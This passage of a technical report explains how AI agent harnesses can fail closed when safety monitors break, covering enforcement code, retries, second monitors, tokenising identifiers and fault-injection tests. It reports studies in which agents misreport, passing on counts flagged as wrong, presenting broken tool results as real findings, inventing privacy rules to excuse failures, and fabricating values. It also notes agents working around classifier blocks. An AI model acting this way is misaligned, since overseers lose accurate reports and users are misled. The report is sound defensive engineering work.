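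Ma and colleagues also ran 448 scripted cases, with no model involved, to test changes in permission between the plan and the action. A version of ARGUS that relied on the original permission carried out all 112 operations whose permission was out of date. A version that checked the permission again rejected all 112, including those in which the authorisation service was unavailable. It still allowed legitimate recovery when the permission remained valid.

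### Failures that look like success

The scanner in these examples reports its failure, but a tool can also fail silently by returning a success code and a plausible result that doesn't answer the request. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) found that 11 of 15 public research services did this for at least one plausible mistake. Ten of them ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name and returned the unfiltered count, which in the worst case was 691 times too large.

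The same fault could expose data in a customer database. If the support agent searches for one customer's tickets and the database ignores the filter, the agent receives every customer's. Dip and colleagues tested public services that mostly hold scientific records, so they didn't measure how often this happens inside companies.

The harness sends extra queries to detect when a service ignores a filter. For example, the counts of open tickets from Leeds and from elsewhere must add up to the total number of open tickets. If 500 tickets are open and the service ignores the city filter, it returns 500 for each query, so the two counts add up to 1,000 instead of 500.

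The researchers used this evidence to test what agents do when they learn that a result is wrong. They gave seven open models counting tasks on a catalogue of 400 records, with faults that repeated on every call. In 77.4% of the runs where a language-model judge that had seen the evidence flagged a count as suspect, the agent reported that count anyway. Agents did the same in 64.4% of the runs where an earlier version of the check gave them a plain warning.

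The agents noticed the warning but still gave the number. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning.

The share of wrong answers depended heavily on what the harness did after its check failed. The last three columns are versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6:

| What the harness did | Seven open models | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
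| No check | 74.0% | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% |
| Warned the agent | 70.1% | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% |
| Warned it and allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% |
| Withheld the number | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

A warning was nearly enough for Sol but didn't help with Luna. The three models come from the same family, so a company can't assume a warning that works on one model will work on its replacement.

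Allowing the open models to give no answer helped them a great deal, but their error rates still ranged from 0% to 59%. Withholding the number worked on every model because the harness no longer depended on how the agent responded to the warning.

Withholding also reduced correct answers under faults. The open models answered correctly in only 2.4% of runs, down from 16.4% without a check, and mostly responded that they couldn't determine the count. Their accuracy on fault-free tasks didn't change. The check also misses some faults because the faulty counts still add up. On six kinds of fault that the researchers devised afterwards, withholding reduced wrong answers only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

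### Faults that agents report as "no data" or as a refusal

An agent's report of a failure can also mislead the people who would otherwise fix it. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four models 30 routine requests, such as looking up an account balance, and made the tools return a success code with an empty, incomplete or garbled result. Of 396 usable responses, 56.6% presented the faulty result as a real finding, for example by telling the user that no such record existed, and 43.2% reported a technical problem.

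In one response, the agent invented a restriction to explain the failure. After Singh added a sentence about prioritising privacy and data security to the instructions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.25% to 3.95% (15 of 380). Nine of the 15 involved medical records. When asked for a patient's allergies, one agent cited "privacy and security protocols" that didn't exist.

The 56.6% figure may be too harsh. One of the four faults was an empty list with a success code, which a healthy database also returns when it finds nothing. The models were also fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. But both mistakes would be serious in a monitored agent. If the scanner breaks and returns an empty result, an agent that reads this as "no account numbers found" will upload the report. An invented refusal exposes no data, but it makes a broken service look like a working safeguard, so nobody repairs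 it.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got a much more encouraging result when the tool reported an error. They asked a Gemini model for values that only a tool could supply, and made the tool fail in eight ways. Under their standard instructions, the model never gave a false answer or a false excuse when the tool returned an error. When the tool returned "ok" with an unusable value, the rate of false answers or excuses depended on the fault and reached 45.3% when a redaction marker replaced the value.

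That last case matters for monitors that redact. The marker protects the real account number, but the agent may invent another number or repeat the marker as if it were the answer. It would probably be safer for the harness to state plainly that it has removed a value.

Sethi and colleagues also found that requiring the model to write a status line, either OK or FAILED, before its answer cut dishonest responses from 14.10% to 0.87% across all eight kinds of failure. The harness can also parse this line instead of interpreting the model's prose. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers examined included instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails.

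### When telling the model is enough

A clear error message led Sethi and colleagues' model to report the problem honestly, while Ma and colleagues' agents carried on after equally clear messages. The difference is probably due to what each failure took away. Sethi and colleagues' model had asked for a value and had none to give, so all it could usefully do was report the problem. Ma and colleagues' agents lost only a safeguard and still had the file and a working tool to send it with. Dip and colleagues' agents were in a similar position, because they had a number to report even though it was wrong.

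Telling the model that a check failed is often enough when the failure leaves it with no protected data to release and the worst outcome is a misleading answer. The message has to state the failure explicitly, and the instructions should give the model an acceptable way to respond, such as a FAILED status. If the agent still holds protected data and has a tool that can send it out, the harness has to enforce the check.

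For the support agent, this gives different answers for different failures:

| What fails | What the agent could still do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| An order lookup returns an error | Tell the customer it can't find the order status | Tell the model |
| An order lookup returns "ok" with no usable value | Invent a status | Have the harness turn the result into an explicit error, then tell the model |
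| A ticket search ignores the customer filter | Quote other customers' tickets | Withhold the results |
| The scanner is down before an upload | Upload the report unscanned | Block every upload of that report until a scan succeeds |

The second response follows from Sethi and colleagues' findings, but they left it for future work, so its benefit is still a prediction.

Telling the agent more about its tools can also improve its choices among the actions that the harness allows. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated Yang and colleagues' tasks and added a note to each tool stating how much power it had. The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. On most models, though, they mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until each ordinary tool had failed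 once, when a second try would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least powerful tool helped more, and in the best case raised the share of tasks completed safely from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half the tasks were still not completed safely, so Parkinson and colleagues recommend such notes as a complement to enforcement.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a classifier checks each tool call, and when it blocks one, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. The Decoder reports that control returns to the user after repeated blocks. Claude can still try to work around a block, but each tool call in the workaround must also pass the classifier. This protection depends on the classifier judging the workaround correctly, and the workaround may look harmless if the classifier doesn't know that an earlier check failed.

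## Exception handling and containment that limit a leak

A harness can enforce a check only if the code at its enforcement point handles errors correctly. For the support agent, this takes about 15 lines of code, with only one path that sends the draft.

### Building the enforcement point

The fail-open code shown earlier stored the monitor's answer as true or false, which left no value for "the check didn't run". A safer verdict has four fields:

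```
kind      ALLOW, BLOCK, REDACT, REFER or ERROR
hash      a short code calculated from exactly what the monitor checked
expires   the time after which the verdict no longer counts
reason    a fixed code, such as TIMEOUT or NO_POLICY
```

The enforcement point then looks like this:

```
function handle(draft, recipient):
    permitted = false
    try:
        package = fixed_copy(draft, recipient, policy_version)
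        verdict = check(package)
        permitted = (verdict.kind == ALLOW
                     and verdict.hash == hash(package)
                     and now() < verdict.expires)
    except error:
        log_type_of(error)
    if permitted:
        send(package)
    else:
        hold(draft)
```

`permitted` starts as false, and only one line can change it. If the monitor crashes, blocks the draft or returns an error, the value stays false and the harness holds the draft. If the handler also fails, for example because the log's disk is full, the new error exits the function before `send` runs, so the draft still doesn't go out.

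The code sends a draft only if the verdict is ALLOW, so it also holds drafts marked REDACT. The harness can submit the redacted text as a new draft, which gets its own check. Other code could bypass these checks if it can call `send` directly, so the company should give the password for its mail server only to this function.

The hash ties an approval to one draft, one recipient and one version of the rules. If the monitor checks two drafts at once and its replies get swapped, the hashes won't match and the harness will hold both drafts.

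Human approvals need the same protection, but products provide it to different degrees. According to *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026), a LangChain component matches approvals to waiting tool calls by their position in a list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

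The same paper examined 17 security advisories about products that acted beyond what somebody had approved. In 12, the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded, so nothing needed to change after the approval. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something like a script or a policy changed. A hash catches such a change only if it covers the thing that changed. For an email attachment, it has to cover the file's contents as well as its name.

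*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can remain unexpired after the task has ended or the data have become more sensitive. The support agent's verdicts need to last only a few seconds, which keeps this risk small. For refunds, the harness should also accept each approval only once. AegisAgent does this, and if two requests try to use the same approval at once, only one succeeds.

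A configuration setting can bypass all of these conditions. In the pseudocode in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026), a missing, invalid or expired certificate leads to a denial, but the code skips this check if the deployment mode is "legacy" or "off". Other checks still run. Such a switch may be useful during installation, but the company needs an alert if anyone changes it later.

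### Passing failures upward

The `handle` function relies on `check` to report failures accurately:

```
function check(package):
    try:
        reply = monitor.call(package, limit = 2 seconds)
        return parse_strictly(reply)
    except timeout:
        return Verdict(ERROR, reason = TIMEOUT)
    except error:
        return Verdict(ERROR, reason = MONITOR_FAILED)
```

Suppose a developer changes the last line to return a complete ALLOW verdict, with a valid hash and expiry time, because the monitor's crashes are annoying customers. `handle` would then send the draft, even though its own code is correct. Gemini CLI's policy check has the same fault.

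*Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) found the same mistake in tools that use language models to look for security flaws in code. One tool treats any reply that doesn't start with "TRUE" as safe, and another turns a reply it can't parse into an empty list of findings. The paper recommends recording "not analyzed" separately from "clean". It also describes a tool that reuses stored verdicts indefinitely, even after the tool has changed. Including the policy version in the hash prevents a similar problem in the support agent, provided somebody updates the version whenever the rules or the monitor change.

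The support agent's parser should also return ERROR for anything except the agreed format. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens genetic designs, records a missing verdict separately from a refusal, which is good practice. But if a model's reply lacks a structured verdict, the software searches the text for "refuse", "flag" and "allow", in that order, so it would apparently count "I would not allow this" as approval.

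A missing policy should also produce an error, preferably before the agent handles any customers. AegisAgent refuses to start if it can't parse its policy file. Retrying won't help, since it can't supply a missing mandate, as *The Last Human Gate* (2026) notes.

### Retries and circuit breakers

Many failures last only a moment, so the harness can reasonably retry the check before it holds a draft. Retrying is safe because a check has no outside effect. Resending an email is riskier, because if the mail server accepted the first attempt but its confirmation got lost, the message goes out twice.

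*Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) built this distinction into a test with 2,400 simulated episodes. Some actions timed out before they had any effect, while others took effect but lost their reply. A separate ledger counted the effects, so duplicates could be detected even when the response was "ok". Similarly, if the support agent's `send` fails, the harness should find out whether the message went out before it tries again.

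The harness should retry only errors, never blocks. A language-model judge may give a different answer each time, and a harness that keeps asking until it hears "allow" will eventually hear it. If the monitor misses 5% of bad drafts on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the share that gets through in three attempts is:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

The company would then expose nearly 29 account numbers a day instead of ten.

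Retries also need a limit. If the harness makes three attempts of up to two seconds each, waiting half a second after the first and one second after the second, it gives up after at most 7.5 seconds. That's fine for email but slow for live chat. If the monitor times out because a draft is long, the later attempts will probably fail too.

When a monitor fails because it is overloaded, retries add to the load. In Nextpoint's summary of Amazon's advice, five layers of software each try a request three times, so one request at the top can become 3⁵ = 243 at the bottom. Amazon therefore recommends retrying at a single layer. AWS's *Retry behavior* describes two further limits. The program waits longer after each failure, with random variation so that many clients don't all retry at once, and it has a retry budget that shrinks with each retry and refills when requests succeed.

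A monitor can also run out of quota when another application on the same account uses up the shared quota. Ma and colleagues describe how this could stop the scanner from accepting requests while the upload service keeps working. The company can avoid this by giving the monitor its own quota.

During a longer outage, waiting 7.5 seconds for every draft achieves nothing, so a circuit breaker should return ERROR immediately. AWS's example settings for agents trip the breaker when half the calls in a 60-second window fail or after five timeouts in a row, then test the service every 30 seconds. At 10,000 drafts a day, the support agent's 60-second window would contain only about seven calls, so four failures would trip the breaker.

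A circuit breaker based on few calls can trip too easily. In a simulation by Brooker (2022), breakers began to trip at about half the expected failure rate, because each client estimated the service's failure rate from only its own calls. AWS recommends storing the breaker's state where every agent can read it. If the harness fails closed, an early trip causes only some unnecessary delays.

### A second monitor

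The harness can also send the draft to another monitor when the first one gives no verdict. If each monitor is down 0.5% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down for:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or 0.0025% of the time

The number of drafts without any verdict falls from 50 a day to one every four days. But if both monitors depend on the same provider and fail only when it does, they always fail together and the number stays at 50 a day.

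Most real pairs of monitors are somewhere in between. Suppose a shared provider is down 0.1% of the time and causes a fifth of each monitor's downtime. Both monitors are then down at the same time a little over 0.1% of the time, which leaves about ten drafts a day without a verdict. The shared provider causes almost all of these joint failures, so the company should look for common networks, passwords and configuration files before it pays for a better second monitor.

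Two monitors that go down independently may still make the same misjudgments. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that models from different companies may share training data, design choices and evaluation methods.

The second monitor also needs evidence to check the output against. Dip and colleagues tested a language-model judge on agents that received wrong counts from faulty services. With the harness enforcing the judge's verdict, 70.8% of the answers were still wrong when the judge saw no extra evidence, compared with 6.1% when it also saw the results of independent queries. Similarly, a backup judge for the support agent needs the customer's record as well as the draft.

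Using a weaker backup allows some leaks but delays fewer replies. If the backup detects 80% of bad drafts and checks the 50 drafts a day that get no verdict, the company exposes one extra number about every five days, and nearly 49 harmless replies a day go out on time.

### Degraded mode and referral to a person

If no monitor answers, the harness can switch to a degraded mode whose operations don't need a verdict. The fixed acknowledgement is the simplest of these. A more useful one is a template:

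"Your order {number} left our warehouse on {date}."

Ordinary code fills the gaps from the record of the customer who is logged in. Because the model writes none of this text, it can't copy a number from an old ticket. The harness should choose the mode, so that the model can't decide that an emergency has started, and should exit the mode once the monitor works again.

Templates answer only the questions somebody expected. If 40% of customers ask about deliveries and the templates cover only those questions, an outage that affects 1,500 drafts still leaves 900 messages for later.

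Protecting data also requires a stricter list of safe operations than some products use. When AegisAgent's audit queue is full, it denies high-risk actions and anything that makes changes, but still evaluates low-risk reads normally. This prevents unrecorded refunds, but reads can also expose data, so the support agent's list should include only reads of the current customer's record.

A person can review the remaining drafts if there aren't too many. At two minutes each, 50 drafts take an hour and 40 minutes, but 1,500 take 50 hours. AWS advises companies to have fallback systems and staff ready for periods when their agents are offline. The reviewers must also have permission to see the data, because sending a draft to someone without permission exposes the data to them.

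### What the customer, the model and the log receive

After a block or an error, the customer, the model and the log need different information:

| Recipient | What to provide | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The same message every time: "We've received your question and will reply soon." | The reason, and any text from the draft |
| Model | One of three codes: try later, revise or stop | The text that the monitor matched, and any explanation from a judge |
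| Log | Time, verdict, reason code, policy version, duration, hash, and whether the draft went out | The draft, and the raw text of any exception |

The customer's message should also arrive after the same delay each time. Otherwise, a quick message might indicate a block and a slow one a timeout.

The model needs only three codes. They cover what it can usefully do next and contain no details for it to repeat to the customer. By default, OpenAI's guardrails library blocks a forbidden tool call and lets the agent explain the problem to the user. That explanation should go through the enforcement point like any other reply.

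Blocked text also shouldn't stay in the conversation history. OpenAI tells developers to add a message only after it passes the checks, because otherwise the program sends the blocked message to the model again on every later turn. A blocked draft should be left out too, because the model could copy the account number from it again.

The harness should calculate the logged hash with a secret key. Without one, anyone who has the hash of a 12-digit account number could recover the number by trying all trillion possibilities, which takes about 17 minutes on a computer that tests a billion a second. Hashing the whole draft makes this harder, but not by much if the rest of the text is standard.

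False alarms are harder to investigate from metadata alone, so the company can keep blocked drafts in a separate encrypted store for a short time. With a limit of seven days instead of 90, the store would hold about 1,330 stray account numbers instead of 17,100.

### Containment that works without the monitor

Exception handling can't help when the monitor is wrong or something bypasses it, so the company should also limit what the agent can expose.

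Weng and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance. A prompt-only constraint is a request in the model's instructions that the model may ignore. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint can't fail, because the model never receives the means to break it. Across the 40 agents they studied, code enforced 78% of all constraints, but 67% of the constraints placed in prompts were only requests.

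The support agent would see less data if code restricted its search to the current customer's tickets. If that removed 90% of the stray numbers, only 20 drafts a day would contain one, and the working monitor would miss one a day instead of ten. If a fail-open harness sent every draft unchecked, it would expose 20 numbers a day instead of 200. However, the agent could no longer learn from how the company solved another customer's problem.

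Tokenising replaces each identifier with a meaningless placeholder (unrelated to the tokens in which a model writes text). The model might write, "Your refund will go to account [ACCT-51]." Just before the message is sent, ordinary code looks up who owns ACCT-51 and inserts the real number only if that person is the recipient. This check establishes whose number it is, which most of the detectors described earlier can't do. If the lookup fails, the customer sees the placeholder instead of the number.

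Tokenising works best for database fields, where code can identify exactly which values are account numbers. In free text, a detector has to find them and will miss some. OpenAI's library can mask personal data before the model reads it, but a masking step that fails open would presumably let the original text through. Tokenising also prevents the model from comparing digits or detecting a typing error, unless the company builds a tool for that. The table that links placeholders to real numbers needs strong protection of its own.

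Restricting recipients limits where data can go. The reply address should come from the customer's record, not from text the model has read. Chepuri and Srivastava apply this rule to robots. Each field of a mission accepts information only from approved sources, so a sign in the robot's camera view can't change the destination. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys similar designs for software, including one that identifies the target before authorising an action, then confirms that the action reaches the same target when it runs.

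A firewall can enforce a list of permitted network destinations even if the harness has a bug. But it wouldn't stop the support agent's usual mistake of sending somebody else's number to a customer who is allowed to receive replies. A broad entry also gives little protection. For example, a rule that permits all of GitHub would have allowed the uploads of screenshots to public repositories.

Finally, the company can remove a capability. An agent without an email tool can't email anyone unless another of its tools can send email. An agent that can run any command on a computer probably has such a tool. *aiAuthZ* (2026) notes that authorisation systems have a related limit, because several permitted calls can combine into an outcome nobody wanted.

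The costs in this table follow from the designs and aren't measurements:

| Measure | What still holds when the monitor fails | What can still get out | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict the search | The agent can't copy tickets it never receives | Errors within the customer's own tickets | No lessons from similar cases |
| Tokenise identifiers | The model has no real numbers to write | Numbers missed in free text, names, diagnoses | The model can't work with the digits |
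| Restrict recipients | Data go only to listed destinations | The wrong data to a listed recipient | No new addresses without approval |
| Remove the tool | The agent can't use that route | Anything sent by another route | A person has to do the task |

*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta. The classifier flagged 85% of violations in a curated set and wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items. On a set of attacks against agents, it flagged only 54% and wrongly blocked 10% of harmless items. The guarantee from such a monitor therefore depends on how closely a company's problems resemble the ones the classifier learned to recognise.

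Rule engines for tool calls are closer to containment. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes FORGE, which guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it, as long as two conditions about the surrounding system hold. In one set of tests, its rules added only about 6% to the median running time. Like other rule engines, FORGE can't judge free text or enforce a rule that nobody has written.

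The support agent should probably have both. Restricting the search and tokenising account numbers would remove most of the stray numbers, so the monitor could mainly check for disclosures with no fixed format.

### Testing the failures on purpose

Engineers test error handling by fault injection, which means causing a failure deliberately and watching what happens. For each test, the company puts an invented account number in a draft, breaks the monitor and records whether the draft went out, what the log contains and whether an alert fired. In every case below, the harness should hold the draft:

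| Fault | How to cause it | What the log should show | When the alert should fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Delay the reply beyond the limit | TIMEOUT | After several in a row |
| Crash | Stop the monitor during a check | MONITOR_FAILED | After several in a row |
| Malformed reply | Cut the reply off halfway | BAD_REPLY | After several in a row |
| Overload | Send ten times the usual traffic | OVERLOADED | When the breaker trips |
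| Missing policy | Start with an empty rules file | NO_POLICY | Immediately |

With monitors at the user input, tool results, tool-call arguments and final output, this makes 20 tests. At the first three points, "holding the draft" means not passing the item to the model or the tool. The company should repeat the tests with the log's disk full and with both monitors down.

A test can also pass when no leak was possible, either because the invented number never reached the draft or because the fault never occurred. Each test therefore needs two controls with the monitor working. The harness must send a clean draft and block the draft with the invented number. The tester also has to confirm that the fault occurred.

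Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, found that most of the checks in a program he had written to verify evidence files were untested. He disabled the program's 112 refusals one at a time, and for 75 of them every test still passed. Adding tests for the defects he had already found didn't improve coverage of the original 112 refusals. Writing a test for each refusal raised the overall score to 94%, though partly because of how he measured it. During the work, his measuring tools also reported success seven times while measuring nothing.

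This is one author's study of his own software, but the method would suit the support agent well. If somebody deletes the line that compares the hashes and every test still passes, no test checks the comparison. AegisAgent's documentation takes a step in this direction by naming the tests for the behaviours in its list of failures.

Several recent tools can inject such faults, though most of them target an agent's ordinary tools:

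- Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, describes an early framework that sits between an agent and its tools and simulates problems such as crashes and timeouts.
- Strands Agents' *Chaos Testing* lets a developer declare which tools should fail in a test without changing the agent's own code. If the monitor runs as a tool, the same method can break it.
- *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) injects delays, timeouts and malformed replies, and marks each fault in the record of the run.
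- *AgentCheck* (2026) injects 12 types of fault. Its five agent configurations passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only about 48% of those in which the tool returned poor data.

The *AgentCheck* results fit the earlier finding that agents cope better with a clear error than with a plausible wrong answer. But *AgentCheck* measures how agents respond to broken tools, not whether a harness withholds data when its monitor breaks.

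In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five applications and injected ten types of fault, including one that changed the monitor's verdict to "pass" for a request it should have blocked. They then removed the signs of the injection from the record of each run, gave the records to five language models, and asked them to identify the likely fault.

When a tool had failed with an explicit error, the models listed the right fault among their top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases. No model did so in more than one of 25 cases for the false "pass", and giving the models a fault-free run for comparison didn't help. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a rule-based detector, and one that knew the policy might do better. But if `check` turns a crash into ALLOW, the company probably can't rely on a language model to find the mistake in the logs later, so the harness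 has to record the error when it happens.

How often to run the tests depends on how quickly a mistake does damage. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends written pass criteria, tests at least once a month, and a rule that blocks the release of any new version that fails. Monthly tests alone would be too slow for the support agent. If somebody misspelled the monitor's model name the day after a test, a fail-open harness could expose about 6,000 account numbers before the next test. The company could also send the live monitor an invented account number every hour and raise an alert unless it returns "block", which would catch the same mistake after about eight exposures.
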